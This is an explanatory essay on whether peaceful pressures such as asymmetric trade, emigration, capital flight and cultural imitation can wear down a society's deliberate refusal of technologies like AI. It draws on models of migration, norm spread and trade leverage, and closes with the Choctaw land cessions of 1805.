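# Can trade, emigration and cultural pull wear down a society's technological restraint?

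## What does it mean for a society to be absorbed without being conquered?

Technological restraint is a society's deliberate choice not to develop or use a technology that it could have. States have given up most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. A country that lacks the engineers to build a reactor is not practising restraint, and neither is one that tried a machine and found it did not work.

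A restraining society is a state, community or bloc that practises restraint while others do not. It can be a religious settlement of a few thousand people or a group of allied countries. Its advanced partner is a richer or technologically stronger society that it trades with or borders. Absorption occurs when peaceful pressure, rather than force, ends a society's restraint or the society itself.

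Ostrey and Calder are invented countries that share an open border. Ostrey, which has three million people, forbids software that does the work of doctors, teachers and engineers, because most of its citizens think people should do that work. Calder has no such rule, and its income per head is four times Ostrey's. Calder does not want Ostrey's territory, and the two governments get on well enough. Will Ostrey and its rule still exist in fifty years?

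### Four channels of pressure

Trade comes first because it doesn't require anyone in Ostrey to change their mind. Ostrey sells timber and fish to Calder and buys medicines that Calder's automated laboratories design. If the trade stopped, Calder would pay a little more for timber, while Ostrey's hospitals would run short of medicines within months. This is asymmetric dependence, in which one side would lose much more than the other if trade stopped. It gives Calder leverage, meaning it can win concessions by threatening to withhold something Ostrey needs. Calder's software firms would like Ostrey's hospitals as customers, and Calder's government may one day make the supply of medicines depend on Ostrey buying the software.

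Emigration is the next channel. An engineer in Ostrey can earn several times as much by moving an hour away. Talent flight, the emigration of skilled people, can reinforce itself, because each doctor who leaves adds to the workload of those who stay. How far this goes is a question for formal models of migration and imitation.

Capital flight is the movement of savings, firms and investment out of a society. If Calder's automated firms pay better returns, Ostrey's savers have an obvious reason to move their money there. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the balance of power between markets and states, describes how capital flight constrains Western governments. They borrow at rates the bond market sets, and politicians who displease investors face capital flight and pressure on the currency. The essay contrasts this with China, where Xi Jinping has at least partly brought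 market forces under control. The strength of this channel therefore depends a good deal on how freely a society lets money cross its border, which is a political choice.

Cultural pull is the attraction that another society's goods, media and way of life exert on people who have not left. Ostrey's teenagers watch Calder's series and visit cousins who have a patient software tutor for every subject, and at eighteen they vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover, describes a related mechanism. As more conversation, entertainment and social life runs through AI systems, a person who stays off them loses more cultural participation and social connection, so abstaining becomes harder even if nobody forbids it. In Ostrey an abstainer gives up little at first, because three million others abstain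 too, but gives up more as more of what people there watch and talk about comes from Calder.

The channels also reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms which profit from replacing people with AI will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. The equivalent in Ostrey would be timber exporters who depend on the Calder trade and pay for the campaign to repeal the rule.

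### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about whether restraint can last often imagine different ways it could end. In the simplest, Ostrey's parliament repeals the rule, either because voters have come to prefer Calder's way of life or because ministers traded the rule for a secure supply of medicines. Ostrey keeps its territory and most of its population, but the restraint is gone.

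When a society shrinks, by contrast, the rule stays on the books, and support for it may even grow, because the people who most disliked it have moved to Calder. But the population falls from three million to one million, and then to a few scattered, ageing villages. Someone who looked only at the laws would think the restraint had succeeded. There is probably no sharp point at which shrinkage becomes absorption. Ostrey can lose many citizens and keep its way of life if it still raises children and staffs its hospitals, but it is disappearing if it can do neither.

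Another case is restraint by permission. The rule stands and the population is steady, but Calder could end the arrangement in any year by stopping the medicines, and has simply had no reason to. Strictly speaking this is not absorption, since Ostrey has lost nothing so far, but Calder now decides whether the restraint continues. Kulveit and colleagues suggest how such a life might feel in their description of the Indigenous cultures of North America. With modern tools these peoples make more elaborate traditional art, spread cultural knowledge more widely and keep up stronger ties between tribes, yet they hold a marginal place within modern states. Because conquest put them in that position, their case illustrates flourishing without much power but is no evidence that trade and culture alone would lead there.

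Permission also comes in degrees. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a study of governments that want control over their own AI, treats sovereignty as a continuum, shaped by how countries spend their resources, build institutions and deal with others. One of its cases is the United Arab Emirates, which wants to run the first fully AI-native government by 2027 on a "sovereign" cloud, in partnership with Microsoft. Unlike a restraining society, the Emirates are eager to adopt AI, but in both cases one can ask what a partner could switch off and how long the society could manage without it.

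A society can be poorer than its neighbours without any of these outcomes. Ostrey, with a quarter of Calder's income, may still have its rule, its people and a year's stock of medicines. The rule causes the income gap, and the voters may have expected that when they agreed to it. Writing on AI policy tends to treat falling behind and being absorbed as the same thing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), for example, reports an argument by a writer named Leicht that the pursuit of AI sovereignty leaves middle powers, the states below the United States and China, on a "permanent periphery". The periphery may be a bad place to be, but a state could stay there for a century and keep all its laws.

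The gap matters because it makes the engineer's move worthwhile, and if it grows wide enough, Ostrey may be unable to pay for medicines at any price Calder would accept. Still, costly restraint can persist for a long time in rich countries. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether choice or competition will decide the long run, gives the example of nuclear power: many countries restrict it more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and so forgo energy and suffer the illnesses that pollution causes. Assadi grants that the example is controversial. The paper also gives a reason for caution about all such cases. Modern societies can give something up because they live far above subsistence, and that surplus would disappear if growth reached its limits and population caught up with it. This suggests that Ostrey's absolute standard of living deserves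 at least as much attention as the gap between it and Calder.

### Dafoe's argument, with and without armies

The general case for expecting restraint to fail owes a lot to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who in 2015 tried to rehabilitate "technological determinism", a phrase scholars mostly use to dismiss each other's work. Dafoe used it for claims about how far technology follows its own course and shapes society. Constructivists, the rival school, stress how people and their interests shape technology. Dafoe argues that they can both be right, depending mainly on the scale of the history being studied. The history of one factory or one decade is full of choices and quarrels, but competition may leave only a few paths open across many societies and long periods.

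Dafoe calls the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Roughly, a technology gives its users an edge in wealth or arms, and societies without it start to lose markets, wars or territory. Either their leaders notice and adopt it, or a society that has adopted it takes their place. Either way, the technology's users end up holding most of the world, whether or not anyone wanted that. Dafoe treats this as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a wider theory that also has room for constructivist accounts and so can include pressures other than armies and markets.

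The rise of farming, in Assadi's account, is a strong example of the mechanism. Farming drew more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farmers grew more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so it is hard to believe that most people would have chosen the change. By contrast, *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, collects cases in which premodern societies diverged in surprising ways and concludes that more paths are workable than one would naively assume. The essay also addresses the concern that we may learn little about modern technology from such cases.

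In the farming story, fighting decided the outcome. There is better evidence from the last two centuries on how much the threat of force matters. *Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, follows twenty major technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, through nearly 160 countries. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread across many states and more slowly when a few states held most of it. They argue that new technology hurts established interests, which lobby against it, and that a government that feels safe tends to give in to them, while one that fears attack or coercion overrides them. They quote Stalin, who in 1931 called the Soviet Union fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and warned that it must catch up in ten or "go under".

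Their formal model makes it possible to see what happens when the threat goes away. A government chooses a level of support for a new technology, s, between 0 and 1. Firms with a stake in the old ways lose as s rises, and consumers gain. Write F(s) and C(s) for how each group values the technology itself, and V(s) for the security that it brings. The government, the firms and the consumers all care about security, so V counts three times, and the government picks the s that maximises

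3V(s) + F(s) + C(s).

V contains a factor τ = p/γ, where p is the chance of a dispute with another country and γ measures how widely the strength of possible adversaries varies. The chosen s rises with τ. If p is zero, V drops out, leaving only F(s) + C(s), the domestic contest between those who would lose from the technology and those who would gain. A society in which most people dislike the technology can then go on refusing it.

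That is an encouraging but fragile result for Ostrey. Milner and Solstad leave open whether a dispute in their model means open war or a negotiated settlement. A threat to stop the medicines could therefore count as a dispute, in which case peace alone would not bring p to zero. F and C can also change, because cultural pull can raise what consumers expect to gain and capital flight can change which firms are left to lobby. The paper's historical measure also tracks how concentrated power was, not how peaceful the world was, and by that measure the Cold War was a period of high concentration.

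Economic competition alone can destroy a firm, because a firm that cannot cover its costs goes bankrupt. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind and perhaps become uncompetitive, and they say more generally that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually give way to those who do not. But a country is not dissolved for having a quarter of its neighbour's income. States have cared so much about relative wealth in large part because wealth pays for armies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which applies this reasoning to AI, distinguishes automated labour as a source of economic competitiveness from military uses that could dominate rivals, and it traces the competition between states to their need for security. If nobody is going to attack Ostrey, its relative poverty no longer threatens its survival in that sense.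 The economic half of Dafoe's argument then has to work through trade, migration, capital and culture, and it is an open question whether these can have the same effect without military pressure that economic and military competition had together.

### A peaceful order after AGI

The question becomes most pressing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Assadi sets a higher bar, requiring AI to perform almost all human labour, including physical work, more cheaply or more effectively than people could. The difference matters for Ostrey because if machines do only cognitive work, Calder may still want Ostrey's plumbers.

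Most writers expect AGI to widen the gap between societies. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on AGI and poorer countries, warns that AGI may set countries on very different paths and favour those that are already strong. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, an essay on priorities for that period, goes further and predicts that human labour will soon become worthless and power will gather with whoever can spend the most on computing.

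A peaceful post-AGI order is a world in which AGI exists, no society conquers another, and all of them respect each other's borders. This is a generous assumption, given how much power a few actors might hold. Under it, Calder may be as rich as it likes, refuse to sell, and welcome every doctor who wants to come. Ostrey may decide who and what enters. Respect for borders does not settle whether Ostrey may also use exit restrictions, meaning laws, taxes or social penalties that make leaving hard or costly.

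Assadi names three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage strong enough for a society to ignore its competitors safely. A peaceful order would give Ostrey much of the safety of a strong defence, but by agreement. Assadi suggests the Andamanese as a historical precedent for such safety. They are islanders in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live much as people did in the Stone Age. Before ships could reach them, the sea shielded them from farming peoples who might have taken their land. But it also kept out traders and foreign goods and gave the young nowhere else to go, so we can't tell from their case whether safety from attack would have been enough to preserve their way of life. Ostrey would be safe from attack too, but it would have an open border with Calder.

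## Do migration and imitation wipe out less attractive ways of life?

Cultural group selection is the theory that customs and institutions spread because groups that have them do better than other groups. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, a study of neighbouring fishing gangs, reduces the theory to two requirements. Groups have to differ in some custom or institution, and some versions have to spread between groups more than others. A gang might copy its neighbours' radios after seeing the antennas on their boats. A good bookkeeping system that outsiders can't see might spread only because gangs without one tend to fail.

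Much of the historical evidence involves force. Smith's review of the field, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), gives the colonisation of the Americas as one clear example. But people can also move to a society that does better, or stay at home and copy it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory, wrote in a 2008 essay that immigration generates far more cultural evolution today than conquest does (quoted in Hawks, *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*). Smith cites an estimate that a trait takes more than 500 years to spread through conflict between groups, and accepts that moving and copying can work faster.

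### Moving to the better society

Boyd and Richerson modelled the effects of migration in "Voting with your feet" (2009). In their model, societies with different customs exchange migrants. People tend to leave poorer, more violent or less just societies for better ones, and more of them leave when the gap is bigger. After they arrive, local adaptation pulls them towards whatever works best there, given what everyone else in that place does. The next round of migration then starts from the new populations.

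If local adaptation is strong, newcomers take up local ways before they can change them. The attractive customs come to predominate because more and more people live where those customs hold, but they never eliminate the others. Suppose that each year 1% of Ostrey's people move to Calder and 0.1% of Calder's people move to Ostrey, perhaps to marry or because they dislike the software. If births match deaths in both places, Ostrey shrinks to a tenth of Calder's size, at which point as many people arrive as leave, and it keeps its rule. If nobody moved to Ostrey, its population would shrink towards zero.

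If newcomers arrive faster than they can adapt to local customs, the customs of the two societies start to mix. The result then depends on both how attractive each way of life is and how many people each society had at the start. So many people can move from a large, unattractive society to a small, attractive one that they change the way of life that attracted them.

*Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium* (Miȩkisz and Płatkowski, 2007) presents a separate model in which people move between two habitats without changing their behaviour when they arrive. Over a large range of conditions, most people end up with the convention that has the higher payoff, even when both habitats were initially heading for the worse one. Less attractive customs therefore seem to survive in large part because migrants assimilate.

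### Copying the neighbours

A custom can spread from one society to another without anyone migrating. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, showed that a norm that benefits a group can spread quickly to other groups by imitation. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5* is a teaching version of this model, with numbers that make the steps easy to follow.

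Everyone follows one of two norms. For Ostrey, let norm 1 be using Calder's software and norm 2 be leaving the work to people. The base payoff is 1. Two people who both follow norm 1 get an extra δ each. Someone who follows norm 1 among followers of norm 2 pays a cost h, which could be a fine, the neighbours' disapproval or the nuisance of using a system that nobody else supports. If a share p of the population follows norm 1, that norm pays better when

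pδ > (1 − p)h,

or in other words when p is above h/(δ + h). With δ = 1 and h = 0.5 the threshold is one third. Below it norm 1 dies out, even if everyone would be better off with it. The model also includes a benefit, g, that followers of norm 1 confer on everyone they deal with. It makes no difference to the threshold, because people who reject the norm enjoy it too.

Norm 1 takes over in one such group, where 60% of people start with it, and fades in another, where only 10% do. If people occasionally compare themselves with someone from the other group, the second group keeps its old norm when 1% of comparisons are with outsiders, but at 2% it wavers for a while and then switches to norm 1.

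The copying rule explains the delay. With g also set to 1, people in the first group earn 3 and people in the second earn about 1, so an observer has an 88% chance of copying the outsider. But the convert still lives among followers of the old norm, earns about 0.5 while they earn about 1, and tends to switch back. The new norm takes hold only if new converts keep arriving until they pass the threshold. Ostrey can raise that threshold. If it increased h from 0.5 to 2, norm 1 would need two thirds of the population instead of one third.

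The threshold also helps explain why starting sizes matter when migration is heavy. If Calder had one million people and they mixed completely with Ostrey's three million, Calder's norm would start with a quarter of the combined population and disappear. If Calder had three million people, its norm would start with half and spread to everyone.

I would not read much into the exact figure of 2%.

Ostrey's teenagers already spend far more of their time than that watching people in Calder. But people in the model can see exactly which norm makes their neighbours rich, and they copy it even though those neighbours live in a different society. The Cultural Evolution Society calls it a strong assumption that people can identify the right norm, and gives the example of the Pacific cargo cults, whose followers built wooden control towers after the Second World War in the hope of American levels of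 wealth.

Imitation can also be partial. Boyd and Richerson found that it lets groups recombine good norms from different places, so Ostrey might adopt Calder's pharmacies and keep its own schools. Hawks counters that laws, schools and family customs depend on each other, so a foreign piece may disrupt the set it joins. But Hawks also notes that Japan used foreign ideas effectively between 1860 and 1930 without mass immigration.

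### How much do newcomers have to assimilate?

Mesoudi (2018) quantified assimilation in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*. The first model has five societies of equal size, each with its own custom. In every round, a share m of all people move at random. A statistic called F_ST measures the remaining differences between societies. It is 1 when each society is uniform and unlike the others, and 0 when they all have the same mixture. For real attitudes, it is often around 0.1.

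Without assimilation, even a little migration wipes out the differences, within about 300 rounds if 1% of people move per round and within 30 if 10% do. Mesoudi then has newcomers and natives alike look at five people around them and favour the most common custom. The strength of this preference, a, runs from 0, where people copy each custom in proportion to how often they see it, to 1, where they always adopt the most common one. When a is 0.1, a custom that five people in ten follow, with the rest split between two others, is adopted 52% of the time instead of 50%.

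With 1% of people moving, that nudge keeps F_ST at about 0.87. With 10% moving, a conformist lean of 0.2 keeps it at about 0.35, still well above the usual real-world level. No amount of conformity helps once more than half the population moves each round. Assimilation also weakens when people mix mainly with others like themselves.

Real migrants seem to adjust quickly enough. Mesoudi finds that they often move about halfway towards local values per generation, though some traits, such as religiosity, sometimes hardly change. Mesoudi calls the comparison with the model very loose because nobody has established whether migrants learn by following the majority.

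Mesoudi's second model is closer to a costly restraint. It concerns a cooperative custom that benefits the group but costs each person who keeps it an amount c. Keepers also pay up to u to punish breakers, who suffer a penalty of up to v. Keeping the custom pays better than breaking it only when the share of keepers is above

(c + u)/(v + u).

With Mesoudi's values of c = 0.2, u = 0.1 and v = 0.5, that share is one half. If c stands for the convenience that people in Ostrey give up, better software in Calder will raise it. At c = 0.4, five sixths of the population must support the rule, and at c = 0.5 no level of support is enough unless Ostrey raises the penalty.

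In this model, the custom usually ends up with more than 80% support or with none. Conformity protects it while it has a majority and speeds up its collapse once it loses that majority. If something similar holds for Ostrey, its rule could look secure until shortly before it fails.

However, both models keep every society at a fixed size, so no society can empty out. They suggest that Ostrey could absorb a fair number of arrivals from Calder, but they do not cover what happens if Ostrey's own people keep leaving.

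### Objections to the theory

Smith's review finds the evidence for some of these mechanisms rather weak. Experiments rarely show people conforming just to conform, especially where cooperation is at stake. In economic games, people tend to copy whoever earns the most, which often makes them less cooperative. They also seem to punish rule-breakers when it will get them better treatment later, rather than simply for breaking a rule. People's stated values can also differ from their behavior. Mukogodo parents in Kenya, for example, say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

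Boyd answers part of this in more recent work, which Smith quotes. He describes the theory as competition between social arrangements that are each stable because following the rules is in people's own interest, so it does not need blind conformity or self-sacrifice. Smith agrees that this version is more plausible, but complains that several theories with different predictions now share one name, which makes them hard to test.

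Smith also argues that groups can redesign their own rules without any competition. In the 1970s the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was overfishing its waters, and after a decade of trial and error it settled on a system of fishing rights that made cheating easy to detect. Such cases are hard to explain with a theory in which groups keep their rules until a more successful group replaces or inspires them. The theory can still explain how new rules spread. When water users in part of California worked out rules for sharing groundwater, surrounding districts borrowed them, and Smith allows that this could count as cultural group selection.

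These criticisms are mixed news for a restraining society. Conformity protects minority customs in Mesoudi's first model, and the experiments support it less than they support copying successful people, the habit that threatens Ostrey. Ostrey's laws and penalties therefore matter more than its people's instinct to fit in. But Alanya's experience suggests that a society can also notice it is in trouble and adjust its rules before it loses them.

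### A century of steady emigration

None of this shows how fast a society would shrink. If births matched deaths in a society of 10 million and it lost a net 0.5% of its people to emigration every year, it would have about 6.1 million people after a century (10 million × 0.995¹⁰⁰). At 1% a year, it would have about 3.7 million, and its population would halve every 69 years.

Birth rates can completely change this picture. The table shows the population in millions after a century, assuming that 2.1 children per woman replace a generation and that a generation lasts 30 years. It ignores delays caused by a population's age structure.

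| Children per woman | No net emigration | 0.5% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 2.5 | 17.9 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 3.0 | 32.8 | 19.9 | 12.0 |

A society with 1.5 children per woman and no emigration shrinks slightly more than one that has replacement-level fertility and loses 1% of its people to emigration every year. With three children per woman, a society can lose 1% a year and still grow. The table probably understates the effect of emigration on societies whose emigrants are mostly young, because they take their future children with them.

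Immigration affects a society's culture as well as its size. A net loss of 0.5% might mean that 1% leave and 0.5% arrive each year. If newcomers have as many children as everyone else and leave at the same rate, the society still has 6.1 million people after a century, but about 2.4 million of them are newcomers or their descendants. Whether the restraint survives then depends partly on whether those 2.4 million have adopted it, and Mesoudi's results help in judging how likely that is.

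The rate of loss is hard to predict. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, report 281 million international migrants, about 3.6% of the world's people. That is a running total rather than a yearly flow, but it suggests that most people stay put despite very large differences in income. Some stay because richer countries won't let them in, so an open border like Ostrey's could well lead to more movement.

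### Borders, and people who want the restraint

The biggest omission from these models is borders, since the models assume people can move wherever life is better. People may not be able to do that even within one island. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, a study of Balinese irrigation groups, describes it as plausible that farmers moved to the more productive groups but finds little evidence that they did. This may be partly because property rights limited their chances to move. Calder could cap the number of people it admits, and Ostrey could choose its immigrants. Ostrey could also try to keep its own people in, but the drawbacks of doing so need separate treatment.

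The models also tend to assume that people know what awaits them. Bell (2023), in *Selection and adaptation in human migration*, describes migrants who are ashamed of having done badly and mislead people at home about how they are doing, so that those people expect too much. In Hyderabad, India, labour migration brought such status that people might regard a returning labourer as the equal of a local doctor. Emigration could therefore continue after the material reasons for it had weakened.

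Most importantly for restraint, the models assume that everyone has the same idea of a good life. Some of Ostrey's citizens would turn down a much higher income because they want human teachers and doctors, and for them Ostrey may be the more attractive society. Suppose that 6 million of the 10 million people in the earlier example feel this way and never leave, while 2.5% of the other 4 million leave each year. Emigration in the first year is still 1%. But if children share their parents' attitude, the population after a century is about 6.3 million, not 3.7 million, and nearly everyone who remains supports the restraint. If instead four in ten of each new generation want to leave, whatever their parents thought, the losses continue. A community like the Amish also has to raise enough children who choose to stay.

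## When does trade with an advanced partner become leverage?

A society can keep its people and its convictions and still need things that only a richer partner makes. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examines how Nazi Germany traded with its smaller neighbours. Hirschman described two ways trade adds to a country's power. The supply effect is the benefit of the goods themselves, such as grain or metals that a country would need in a war. The influence effect is the leverage a country gains when other countries need to trade with it.

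In 1938 Bulgaria depended far more on trade with Germany than Germany did on trade with Bulgaria. Germany supplied about half of Bulgaria's imports and bought nearly 60% of its exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Hirschman thought such dependence grows with how much a country gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and how strong the local interests that rely on it are. Germany often paid above world prices in south-eastern Europe, so exporters there had little reason to look for other buyers and good reason to want friendly relations with Berlin.

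### Measuring one country's hold over another

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, turned Hirschman's idea into a number. They start with how much country *n* depends on country *i*:

dependence of *n* on *i* = sum over all goods of (1/θ) × (*n*'s imports of the good from *i* ÷ *n*'s total imports)

The trade elasticity, θ, measures how easily buyers switch between suppliers of a good. If θ is 2, a supplier that raises its price by 1% loses about 2% of its sales relative to its competitors, and if θ is 8, it loses about 8%. The power of *i* over *n* is *n*'s dependence on *i* minus *i*'s dependence on *n*.

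Suppose Ostrey gets 90% of its imports from Calder, and Calder gets 5% of its imports from Ostrey. If every good has an elasticity of 2, Calder's power over Ostrey is (0.90 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.43. If every good has an elasticity of 8, it is about 0.11. The trade is just as lopsided in the second case, but Ostrey could find other suppliers more easily.

The measure weights each good by how much a country spends on it. If medicines make up 10% of Ostrey's imports, nine tenths of them come from Calder, and their elasticity is 2, they add 0.09/2, or 0.045, to Ostrey's dependence. Electronics that make up 40% of imports, all from Calder, add 0.05 if their elasticity is 8. Calder's medicines add almost as much as its electronics, although Ostrey spends less than a quarter as much on them. But a cheap drug that keeps people alive will still add little to measured dependence unless its elasticity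 is very low.

The formula comes from a bargaining model in which countries first place their import orders. A dispute may then break out, and either government can pay a fixed cost to open negotiations, in which it threatens to withhold one kind of good. The other side can threaten to retaliate. Both know roughly what a stoppage would cost, so they settle before it happens, and the more dependent country makes a payment or political concession worth half the difference between the two threatened losses. Neither government opens negotiations if the likely gain is smaller than the cost of negotiating.

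Calder can therefore have great power over Ostrey and never use it, because they have nothing to quarrel about. Liu and Yang think of allies this way. Their model also explains how a country can become dependent without anyone deciding that it should. A hospital in Ostrey that buys the cheapest medicine has no reason to consider what its order adds to Calder's power, but a government that expects disputes does, and it might put a tariff on such imports, with a higher rate for goods that are hard to replace.

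### Does the weaker side give way?

Liu and Yang calculated their measure for pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021 and compared it with a database of diplomatic events that a computer program had compiled from newspaper reports. When the imbalance of power between two countries rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change for that pair, their recorded dealings rose the following year by 38.4% at the average level of engagement and 18.8% at the median. The estimate allows for total trade between the two countries and the difference in the size of their economies.

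Diplomacy also affects trade, so Liu and Yang ran a second test. They predicted each country's power from what its partners had imported before 2000 and from how its exports to the rest of the world had changed since. This predicted power still led to more engagement. The link was especially strong for chemical products, medical instruments and machinery. Trade statistics count medicines among the chemical products, so Ostrey has reason to worry about what it buys as well as how much.

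But the count of engagements doesn't measure concessions. The database covers both friendly and hostile events, and the main analysis ignores which country started them. One of Liu and Yang's examples is Thailand's 2011 request that Japan give a visa to an exiled former prime minister. A visit by Calder's trade minister would raise the count whether its purpose was to demand the repeal of Ostrey's rule or to sign a fishing agreement. Liu and Yang say they cannot judge the outcomes, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talks. Their results are good evidence that dependence gives governments more to discuss, but much weaker evidence about which government gets what it wants.

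In theory, Calder should also win fewer concessions than the dependence figures suggest, because leverage is greatest when the buyer is getting a good deal that it could lose. If Calder's drug companies already charge the most Ostrey will pay, they have turned Ostrey's need into profit, and Ostrey would be little worse off if it stopped buying. To get a political concession as well, Calder's government would have to make the companies accept a lower price.

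### The protection of a small alternative

Liu and Yang's measure rises in a straight line, so a supplier that goes from 85% to 95% of a country's imports gains no more than one that goes from 5% to 15%. They use this as an approximation that works well when shares are small. It is misleading for a near-monopoly, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, make clear. They ask how much the effective price of a country's foreign supplies rises if a dominant power withholds the share ω that it controls. With the trade elasticity θ used above, the price is multiplied by

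(1/(1 − ω))^(1/θ).

The table shows the result for several values.

| Share the dominant power controls | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 1.8 |

If a good is hard to replace (θ = 1), a cut-off multiplies its price by 20 when the dominant power controls 95% of the supply, but by less than 7 when it controls 85%. At 100% the price would be infinite. The differences are much smaller for a good with close substitutes. The damage to the economy also depends on how much the country spends on the good and whether it can make its own.

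*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a plain-language account of this research, uses finance as its main example. The United States and its allies control 80 to 90% or more of the global financial services that many countries use, such as payment systems. Clayton and colleagues argue that a rival with a 10% share would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure, so the small size of the Chinese alternatives should reassure American officials less than it often does. After the United States and its allies imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the far larger financial sanctions of 2022 had less effect than many people expected.

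A restraining society can therefore become much safer without matching its partner's technology. Ostrey could pay human chemists to make older medicines at several times Calder's price, or buy a tenth of its supply from a third country. Most patients would still take Calder's medicines, but Ostrey would be paying for the ability to expand another source quickly. The calculation assumes that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases, so the first months of a stoppage would be worse than the table shows, though a stockpile would help.

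The alternative supplier also has to be independent, because two suppliers that would stop selling at the same time protect Ostrey no better than one. Clayton and colleagues calculate that a coalition of the United States and its allies has much more power than the United States alone.

### Why a strong partner might hold back

A dominant power can lose its leverage if other countries expect it to use it. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, other countries choose their policies first, knowing that the dominant power will press them later. Each finds it best to stop using the dominant power's services entirely and rely on poorer ones made at home. All of them end up worse off than if they had shared one system without coercion. If the dominant power can bind itself in advance, for example by submitting to the rules of an international organisation, other countries keep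 more of their trade with it. It can ask less of each country, but it has more partners and more power overall.

This argument is weak for Ostrey because Calder would hardly notice if Ostrey alone stopped buying. Calder has a strong reason to restrain itself only if larger customers are watching and would start building their own alternatives if it treated Ostrey badly.

An advanced country's trading partners would probably be watching their relations with it. Liu and Yang studied close elections in which a change of government shifted a country's relations with others. When relations got worse, the country's partners tended to import less from it, which reduced its leverage over them.

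In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman wrote that the 1945 book had also missed how economic dependence can set off forces that work against it. The weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it. It can also concentrate its diplomacy on one or two important partners, while the stronger country has to deal with the whole world. Calder's foreign ministry might have one junior official working on Ostrey, whose own ministry would have its best people working on Calder.

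The point about desire fits the formal theory in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2023), which assumes that a country or firm gives in only if losing access would hurt it more than giving in. If most people in Ostrey would sooner go without Calder's medicines than give up human doctors, a threat to the medicines will fail. Calder could then threaten several things at once, such as medicines, bank transfers and spare parts. Clayton and colleagues regard this ability to combine threats as the main source of a great power's economic strength. A real stoppage would also severely test Ostrey's resolve, because the patients who suffered first would be a minority, and some of them may never have supported the rule.

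### Choctaw debts and American land

The Choctaw, a farming and hunting people in what is now Mississippi and Alabama, lost land through trade debts in the early nineteenth century. Richard White describes this in *The Roots of Dependency* (1983), a history of how three Native American peoples lost the means to support themselves. For decades before that, the Choctaw had benefited from what White calls the play-off system. The rival powers France and Britain both wanted them as allies and supplied them with guns, cloth and metal tools, often as gifts, and the Choctaw could turn to one when the other became too demanding.

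The Choctaw lost bargaining power when France gave up its claims in the region in 1763. British traders brought large amounts of rum, and Choctaw hunters killed more and more deer to pay for it. Competition between Spain and the newly independent United States restored some of that bargaining power, but Spain withdrew from most of the disputed territory in the 1790s. By then the Choctaw still needed imported goods, but the deer whose skins paid for them were scarce.

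Traders covered the gap with credit. The main creditor was Panton, Leslie and Company, a firm of Scottish merchants based in Spanish Florida. Its successor, John Forbes and Company, pressed for repayment. The United States had its own reasons to want the debts settled in land.

President Thomas Jefferson explained the policy in a private letter of February 1803 to William Henry Harrison, governor of Indiana Territory. Jefferson was writing about Native American nations generally. He wrote that the government would expand its trading houses and be glad to see influential members of these nations run into debt, because people who owed more than they could pay became "willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". The trading houses would also sell at cost, which private traders could not afford to do, so that these alternative suppliers would leave.

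Jefferson was also in a hurry because France was about to take back New Orleans from Spain, and he expected the nearby nations to resist giving up land once they could hope for French protection. A second power on the Mississippi might have revived the play-off system, but the United States ended that possibility within months by buying Louisiana from France.

In November 1805, Choctaw leaders signed the Treaty of Mount Dexter, which gave up about 4.1 million acres of Choctaw land. The United States agreed to pay $50,500, or a little over one cent an acre, and set aside $48,000 of it for the Choctaw's debts to traders and for claims over damaged property. The Choctaw would also receive goods worth $3,000 a year. Three leading chiefs each got $500 and a yearly payment for as long as they held office.

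These personal payments, like Jefferson's interest in the debts of influential individuals, fit a theoretical argument in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) that a great power can gain by pressing private firms or people instead of their government, because private actors take less account of how giving in affects everyone else. A merchant or chief who clears a personal debt bears only a small part of the loss of the land.

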